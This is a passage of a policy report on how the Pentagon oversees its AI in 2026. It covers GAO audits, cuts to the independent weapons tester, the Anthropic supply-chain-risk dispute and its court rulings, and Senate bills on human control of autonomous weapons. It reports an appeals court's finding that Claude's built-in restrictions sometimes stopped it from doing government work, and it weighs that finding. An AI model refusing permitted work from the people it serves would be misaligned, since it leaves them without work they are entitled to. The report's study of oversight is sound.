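The complaints about procurement are more convincing. In November 2026 Hegseth issued new guidance on weapons that shoot down drones. It was aimed at approval processes that Vincent (2026) calls historically lengthy in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Many of these weapons would be exempt from the senior review because they defend bases and ships, so the ethics policy is unlikely to have caused any delays. Parts of the January strategy also deal with inefficiency. For example,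 when one office has given a piece of software security authorization, others should be able to accept it without repeating the whole process.

However, the argument about procurement doesn't justify treating testing and certification as the same kind of obstacle as contracts and duplicate paperwork, as Hegseth's list does. If contracts and paperwork cause most of the delay, the Pentagon can remove those delays and keep the tests. Grouping them together would make sense if testing also caused much of the delay and found few important faults, but the strategy gives no figures for either.

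Review can make adoption faster. Horowitz argues that soldiers who know a weapon has passed an extra check will trust it more and use it more effectively. A commander who doubts that an agent was properly tested may leave it switched off, in which case fielding it months sooner would achieve nothing.

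## Audits of whether the safeguards are carried out

Auditors who checked whether the Pentagon was carrying out the required testing and human oversight of AI found projects that only partly followed its principles, an oversight office with seven of its ten posts empty, and an independent testing office with about half its former civilian posts. All three problems began before the January 2026 AI strategy, so the strategy can't have caused them, though it may be prolonging them. Rivalry with foreign powers explains some of the decline, but probably less than the Pentagon's language about a race suggests.

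### The October 2026 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. A Senate report on the 2025 defense bill called for GAO to review how the Pentagon was carrying out its guidance on responsible AI. GAO published the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026.

Responsible AI is the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. A memo from the deputy defense secretary in May 2021 set out six tenets for applying them, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The tenets encourage oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The planners expected these steps to speed up adoption by building trust. But the tenets don't bind a project as a directive would. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who led the Government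 Accountability Office's review, in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI use. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives these results:

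| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| An oversight body, set up or begun in guidance | 9 had one |
| Oversight activities, set up or begun in guidance | 7 had them |
| Requirements that match the responsible-AI tenets | 4 had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 didn't know |
| Risks identified in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |

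In military purchasing, a requirement states what a system must be able to do. If no requirement reflects the tenets, a contractor can deliver everything the Pentagon asked for without including, for example, a way to monitor the system once troops are using it. Its engineers may add monitoring anyway, so the system may still be safe. Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, and this may be why three officials didn't know about monitoring. But monitoring is usually easier to design into a system than to add later, so an early stage is a good time to decide whether to include it.

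Some components had practical difficulties that a stricter rule would not have solved. The Marine Corps reported that the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force complained that it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

Ten uses are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and GAO warned against generalizing from them. The department had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO also relied on what officials reported about their own projects, so their reports of problems are more believable than their reports that safeguards were in place. Still, the survey shows that some projects had no requirements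 based on the Pentagon's tenets four years after it issued them.

### Three people and a council without a charter

Officials told GAO they could apply the tenets better with more access to people who understood them. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is supposed to provide that help. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for it, including an AI ethicist, but the division had filled only three by February 2026. If those three people did nothing else, they could give each of the 378 AI uses about two working days a year. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still unfinished.

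The division belongs to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, which used to report directly to the deputy defense secretary. Since August 2025 the office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who now also runs the Barrier Removal Board. Officials told GAO that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during the restructuring that followed.

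The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where its components are meant to solve shared problems. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components said they had problems during that time that it could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was setting up its own oversight and had trouble finding out what others did. Bot Mutiny reports that the council still has no charter defining its duties or how often it meets, and that GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

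GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out, and did not answer when NPR asked for a timetable. Filling the posts will be harder than writing the charter, because the officials in charge had already told GAO not to expect the posts to be filled.

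In the 2026 defense authorization act, Congress provided for a testing sandbox, a team drawn from several offices to evaluate AI models, and a governance subcommittee to settle who is accountable for AI oversight. In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had set up none of them and had missed all three deadlines.

### Why Congress created an independent tester

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent tester of weapons in realistic conditions, with the kind of troops who will use them. Before 1983, the people buying a weapon also oversaw these tests. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) says Congress created the office after reports that this conflict of interest had led to poor testing and to weapons that performed badly in the field. The *Fact Sheet* from POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, cites M16 rifles that malfunctioned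 in Vietnam and embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York air-defense gun.

Competitive pressure was part of the problem even then. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, written while Congress was considering the bill, warned that decision makers were giving test results too little weight. It blamed the pressure of a program's national priority, the enemy threat, long lead times and special interests. The summaries that the Pentagon sent to Congress sometimes left out test results and known weaknesses. Congress passed the law "over vehement objections from both Pentagon leadership and the defense industry", according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*

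The armed services still run the tests. The independent office approves their test plans and watches the tests. Before full production begins, it must tell the defense secretary and Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat. It cannot stop production, so its influence comes mainly from its freedom to tell Congress what a service would prefer to leave out.

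GAO's 1997 study of 13 weapons includes a case in which independent oversight of testing exposed a fault. The Army had made more than 50 design changes to its Javelin anti-tank missile since testing it in 1993. It considered technical tests sufficient and planned no new operational test until more than a year after full production began. The independent test office insisted on an earlier operational test and had soldiers carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a faulty wiring harness, which the Army redesigned. An AI agent also changes after testing whenever its supplier replaces the underlying model, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

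Service officials complained that the office demanded tests they considered unnecessary or couldn't afford. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel called the office's oversight excessive, and a year later the Pentagon proposed a law to reduce its powers. GAO objected that the proposal addressed "perceived rather than documented problems", and Congress did not adopt it. In 1995 a House committee recommended abolishing the office. In a Senate speech, *Operational Test and Evaluation*, Pryor (1995), a sponsor of the 1983 law, compared abolishing it to letting students grade their own exams. The Senate had already voted unanimously to keep the office, and it survived.

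### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate any functions that the law did not require or that others duplicated, and to cut its civilian staff. It had seven days to carry this out. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian positions in each part of the office before and after the order. The totals and two of the areas were:

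| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The office oversaw 265 weapons programs in 2024 and 173 in 2025, a drop of about a third, while its civilian positions fell by about half. It had roughly three programs per civilian position before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. These ratios leave out military staff and contractors, but staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, some in fields they didn't know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

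Some programs left the list for reasons other than the cuts. The Air Force's largest bunker-busting bomb came off after it worked as intended against Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. GAO also found that several factors had shortened the list. Other removals are harder to justify. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* finds that the number of programs marked for operational testing fell from 251 to 152. One of the programs removed was the Army's new infantry rifle, the XM7, which, like the M16, introduced a new type of ammunition. Defense officials confirmed the shorter list, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025).

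The office covers even less of the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing, which gets new equipment to troops sooner by skipping some of the usual steps. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs. In February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staff worried that the services might choose the fast track to avoid some tests. GAO reports this concern but doesn't say that any service has done so.

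Outsiders can also see much less of the results. Terrill (2026) reported in August, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the Pentagon had stopped publishing its weapons testing reports. POGO found that the Pentagon had also removed links to 25 years of earlier reports, and POGO 
posted copies online.

The Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to save money. Senator Warren's office (2026) released a letter to Hegseth that called them reckless and complained that the department had given Congress no analysis to justify them. By June 2026 the testing office was analyzing its own staff and workload, but only because Congress had asked it to.

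The 1983 law is still in force, and it probably saved the office from complete closure, because Hegseth's order spared the functions that the law requires. But the law didn't guarantee enough people to carry them out. The three Pentagon safeguards compare as follows:

| Safeguard | Who owned it? | Could the users waive it? | Did it cost speed? | If it lapsed, what restored it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
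| Responsible-AI tenets and council | Pentagon leaders, with each component applying the tenets | In effect, because the tenets aren't binding | Some, mostly before use | The council resumed in August 2025; most posts were still empty in February 2026 |
| Independent tester | Congress by law, but the defense secretary controls its staff | Not for programs on its list | Yes, before full production | 15 positions returned by January 2026 |
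| The three bodies in the 2026 defense act | Congress, but the Pentagon has to create them | Not formally, but it let the deadlines pass | Too early to tell | None existed in August 2026 |

### Civilian agencies and the April deadline

The White House budget office gave civilian agencies until 3 April 2026 to put human oversight and other minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. Audits from before the deadline suggest that some would struggle to meet it. GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025 and ten executive-branch groups that help oversee or advise on AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which used AI for more purposes in 2024 than in 2023, told GAO that it had difficulty complying with federal policy, finding enough money and technical resources, and hiring people with AI skills.

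Auditors can start with the inventories that agencies publish of their AI uses. GAO drew on the inventories of 11 agencies for a review of generative AI, but the Pentagon is exempt from submitting one. GAO also examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies. It recommended that all four require officials to systematically collect lessons from AI purchases, and all four agreed. An agency that doesn't collect these lessons could buy an agent with a flaw that another agency has already found.

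None of these audits tested whether people were reviewing high-impact decisions by the deadline, so they don't show whether agencies complied. Inventories alone couldn't show this either. If a welfare office reports that a clerk reviews every refusal its agent drafts, the entry is the same whether the clerk spends ten minutes on each or fourteen seconds. An auditor would need a random sample of refusals, the time clerks spent on them, the number of drafts clerks rejected, the number of refusals that were overturned on appeal, and any written waivers.

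### How much of this is rivalry

The timing is evidence against rivalry being the main cause of the Pentagon's weak AI oversight. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, under the Biden administration and more than a year before Hegseth's strategy. According to GAO, its staff were busy with a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks, so other safety work had displaced the council's. Before the 2025 cuts, the DoD Office of Inspector General had found that the duties of the chief digital and AI office were unclear because the Pentagon was late in issuing basic documents. The department had also not fully identified its AI workforce, and told GAO that it needed more money to finish. The council seems to have lapsed without anyone deciding to stop it, rather than because officials chose to take more risk.

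Personnel policy then made the shortage worse. Kane and Chaudhry report that the responsible-AI office began building clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026 but lost staff to a buyout program and a return-to-office order. Both policies applied across the federal government, including to agencies with no foreign rival. Replacing the lost staff is slow because a new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance.

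The independent tester lost about half of its positions, which general downsizing doesn't explain. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, or roughly 10% of the total. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the department's budget for fiscal 2026 rose by more than 13% to $1 trillion. At an assumed $250,000 each, the tester's 44 missing positions would cost $11 million a year, about a thousandth of 1% of that budget. Spending less on contractors would save more, but it is hard to believe that the Pentagon's leaders chose a smaller tester because they couldn't afford the old one.

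Rivalry may have influenced that choice. Hegseth has called the purchase of new weapons "unacceptably slow" and ordered changes to put the military on a wartime footing. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's failure to deter China. But officials and legislators also tried to weaken or abolish the tester in 1994 and 1995, after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no comparable military rival. They wanted to speed up purchasing and shrink the Pentagon's central staff. The military services and contractors always have reasons to dislike an outside tester, and a rival gives them a more persuasive argument for weakening it.

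The Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating the AI projects it most wanted, according to Kane and Chaudhry, as well as the deadlines for the three bodies in the defense act. Delays to both the projects and the safeguards suggest that it lacks people who can build or check these systems. If it were deliberately giving up safety for speed, the projects should have been on time. It also has more to check, because in May 2026 it raised the number of companies that may supply advanced AI models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

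Better testing might even speed up the Pentagon's weapons programs, which report that problems found during testing contribute to delays. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends involving testers from the start and testing in repeated rounds, as leading companies do to get complex products to market quickly. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy to get continuing feedback from the people who use its weapons. The Pentagon's testing office will have difficulty joining projects earlier because it has lost half its positions.

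Rivalry seems to explain why the Pentagon has left these gaps open better than it explains how they arose. The Pentagon's budget is growing, and it could hire seven people for its responsible-AI office if its leaders considered the work urgent. In January 2026 Hegseth cited the race in military AI when he complained about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Officials, however, attribute the vacancies to the restructuring of the AI office. If they are right, the Pentagon will probably fill the posts once the restructuring ends.

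## Limits set by suppliers, Congress and the courts

The Pentagon's leaders can relax most of the safeguards on its AI, but suppliers, Congress and the courts are harder for them to control. Even so, in February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over two limits on its Claude models and banned the company only three days later. Courts have since disagreed about whether the punishment was legal, and Congress is considering limits of its own.

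### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not at first treat these prohibitions as a security risk. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

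In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January Hegseth's AI strategy required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic limited the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare because it believed the model was not yet reliable enough for work where a mistake could be grave. Better models could eventually resolve that concern. The company's main objection to surveillance was that existing law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans, a gap that only new law could close.

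The Pentagon argued that the military, not a company, should decide how to use a lawful tool. Its negotiator, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time when it needed an exception to a limit. A commander facing an attack could reasonably find that unacceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

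The Pentagon has a good argument about accountability, since voters can't remove a company's executives and a company can drop a well-intentioned limit for bad reasons. But "any lawful use" allows whatever the law doesn't prohibit, and no American law bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction on them is the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

### From ultimatum to ban

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, because they treated Claude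 as both too dangerous to use and essential to the Pentagon.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense.

The United States attacked Iran the following day, still using Claude to help prioritize targets. This was within Anthropic's limits because officers still approved the strikes. Claude's continued use shows that the Pentagon needed much longer to end its dependence on a supplier than to ban it.

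Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo from Michael, who had been negotiating with the company. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract language.

### Two courts, two answers

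The Pentagon relied on two laws that let it exclude suppliers to protect its computer systems. One, which Congress first enacted in 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, from 2018, defines that risk similarly but refers to "any person". Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

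Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticizing the government's views on AI, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the 2010 law. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't change a model or shut it down once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, although the government had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

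Four weeks later the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing government work. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform as needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its opinions.

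The rulings apply different laws, so both could be right, but they also interpret the same events differently. Lin's order describes both refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic's work to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a contractor, questioned Claude's use. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

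The majority's concern about unpredictability is stronger, because nobody can inspect a model and list everything it will refuse to do. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before using it, which is the best way to find unexpected refusals.

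The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling would expose American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

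Supporters of the Pentagon think Lin gave too little weight to its operational needs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military can't base its plans on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief for the government in the appeals case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon wouldn't have to buy Claude or accept the company's limits on its use.

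### Why one supplier's limit is weak

Even before the ban, Anthropic's limits depended on the Pentagon's cooperation. They were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. The model had no lock, like those on nuclear weapons in Europe, to stop an officer from breaking the terms.

The Pentagon could also buy from someone else. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". In May the Pentagon increased the number of suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Since the January strategy requires the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, these suppliers have presumably accepted some version of it. Some employees of OpenAI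 and Google disagreed with that position and filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

A limit is much less likely to hold when the Pentagon has more suppliers. If each supplier had an independent 50% chance of insisting on the same limit, the chance that eight suppliers would all insist on it would be 1 in 256. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. But after February they could also see what might happen to a company that refused. The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, added a clause on ending contracts with companies that set limits.

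Suppliers therefore also race against each other. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a competitor can afford more caution when it has a larger lead, and the same should be true of a company selling AI to the Pentagon. Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, provides some evidence. In April, less than two months after Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products, news reports cited in Lin's order indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The government was willing to work with a supplier it had banned to get a product it wanted. This does not show that the Pentagon would have accepted the two limits in exchange.

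If all the leading suppliers insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon would have to accept it, use a worse model or force a company to comply. But an agreement among competitors to refuse business could break antitrust law, and any company that left the agreement would gain a large customer.

A supplier could also train its model to refuse certain tasks, which would be harder to get around than a contract. But the appeals court counted Claude's built-in restrictions as part of the security risk. If that ruling stands, a supplier that builds in effective limits gives the Pentagon a stronger legal reason to exclude it. A law that applied to every supplier would avoid both problems, because the Pentagon could not escape it by switching companies.

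### What the Senate committee would require

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy. Liang reports that most of the text comes from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

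The draft would write into law the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires, along with the directive's review process. It would also make the requirement more specific:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down.
- The system must give them enough information to monitor it, and have a fail-safe that lets them take manual control.
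- It must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The independent tester must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The Pentagon must keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near-misses.

As Liang describes it, the draft requires a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can intervene, but it does not require a person to approve each target. An officer who approved targets in 20 seconds could still comply. The draft's record of near-misses may be more valuable than its wording on judgment. With such a record, the Army might have had to examine Patriot's close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991. The testing office has shrunk, however, and would have trouble carrying out its role.

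The draft's only absolute ban is on using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out, so an AI agent could still help choose targets for a nuclear strike.

Senator Mark Kelly proposed a provision requiring "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that it would write Directive 3000.09 into law, effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive, and block the elimination of human involvement in the "kill chain". The last claim is probably overstated, because the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. Kelly's provision would make the existing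 rule harder to repeal without making it much stricter. If Congress also wrote the directive's exemptions and its waiver for urgent military need into law, the Pentagon could keep using them as it does now.

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a separate bill, but the committee did not adopt it as its base text. Liang finds the committee's draft less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals, including Slotkin's. One of Anthropic's two limits covered surveillance, and the other ruled out the autonomous weapons that the draft endorses. So even if the draft becomes law, it will replace only some of the prohibitions in the company's contract.

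### A stricter alternative

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June, would require senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The same requirement would apply to semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets, though the bill exempts some systems from this review. The bill would close much of the gap in Directive 3000.09 that lets a weapon avoid senior review because an operator briefly approves its target.

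The bill would also require operators and commanders to analyze a system's output, and would require the Pentagon to record what they did. An investigator could then find out whether a reviewer had examined a target before approving it. According to Liang, the committee's records cover the machine's data and logic. Those records would show why the software proposed a target, but not how carefully anyone checked it.

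Under Schiff's bill, a drone or other unmanned platform that lost contact with its operator, as can happen under jamming, could attack only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. Ukraine's terminal guidance would probably be allowed, because the pilot marks the target before the link fails, but a drone that searched for its own targets after losing contact would be barred. In the Pacific, such a rule might rule out weapons like the missile Horowitz describes, which hunts aircraft where radios don't work, although it is unclear whether a missile fired from a crewed aircraft would count as an unmanned platform.

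The bill requires a named commander to answer for "each engagement or class of engagements" and to exercise ultimate control over the use of force. Naming one person helps counter the diffusion of responsibility that contributed to the strike on the school at Minab. But allowing one commander to answer for a whole class of engagements weakens the requirement, because a general could be responsible for thousands of strikes without looking at any of them.

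### Where the 2027 act stands

The committee sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly had written part of the AI section but voted against the bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

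There was no sign of an agreed final text by early December 2026. Both versions address AI. The House committee's bill, for example, would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. But negotiators can weaken or drop either chamber's provisions. The Pentagon's revision of the directive is also overdue. If the Pentagon publishes it before Congress finishes the act, Congress will have to decide whether to write the old rules or the new ones into law.

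### How quickly the Pentagon can remove each limit

| Check | Can the Pentagon remove it alone? | How quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's contract terms | Yes, by changing supplier | Three days from ultimatum to ban, and about six months to replace the software |
| A law | No, but it can use any waiver in the law or fail to comply | Repeal needs another act of Congress, which usually takes months |
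| A court ruling | No, but it can appeal or rely on a different law | Months, unless a higher court suspends the ruling sooner |

The supplier's limit was the quickest both to create and to remove. Anthropic could write a prohibition into its usage policy without anyone else's consent, while the Senate committee's provisions have been waiting for a final vote since June. A supplier may be able to restrict a new use of AI before Congress has held a hearing on it, but the restriction lasts only as long as the Pentagon needs that supplier.

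Neither court ruling decided how much human review a weapon needs. Lin's ruling protects a supplier from some kinds of punishment for setting limits, but the Pentagon can still buy from a company that sets none. The ruling came exactly six months after Trump's order, when the phase-out period was due to end. That delay matters more for a small company than for a large one, because a small company might have given in or gone out of business by then.

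A law is the only one of the three limits that the Pentagon can neither cancel nor avoid by changing supplier. The Pentagon can still ignore a law, as it did when it missed the deadlines for the AI oversight bodies in the 2026 defense act. So Congress would have to send people to inspect the records of target reviews, much as members of its atomic energy committee inspected the nuclear bases in 1960.
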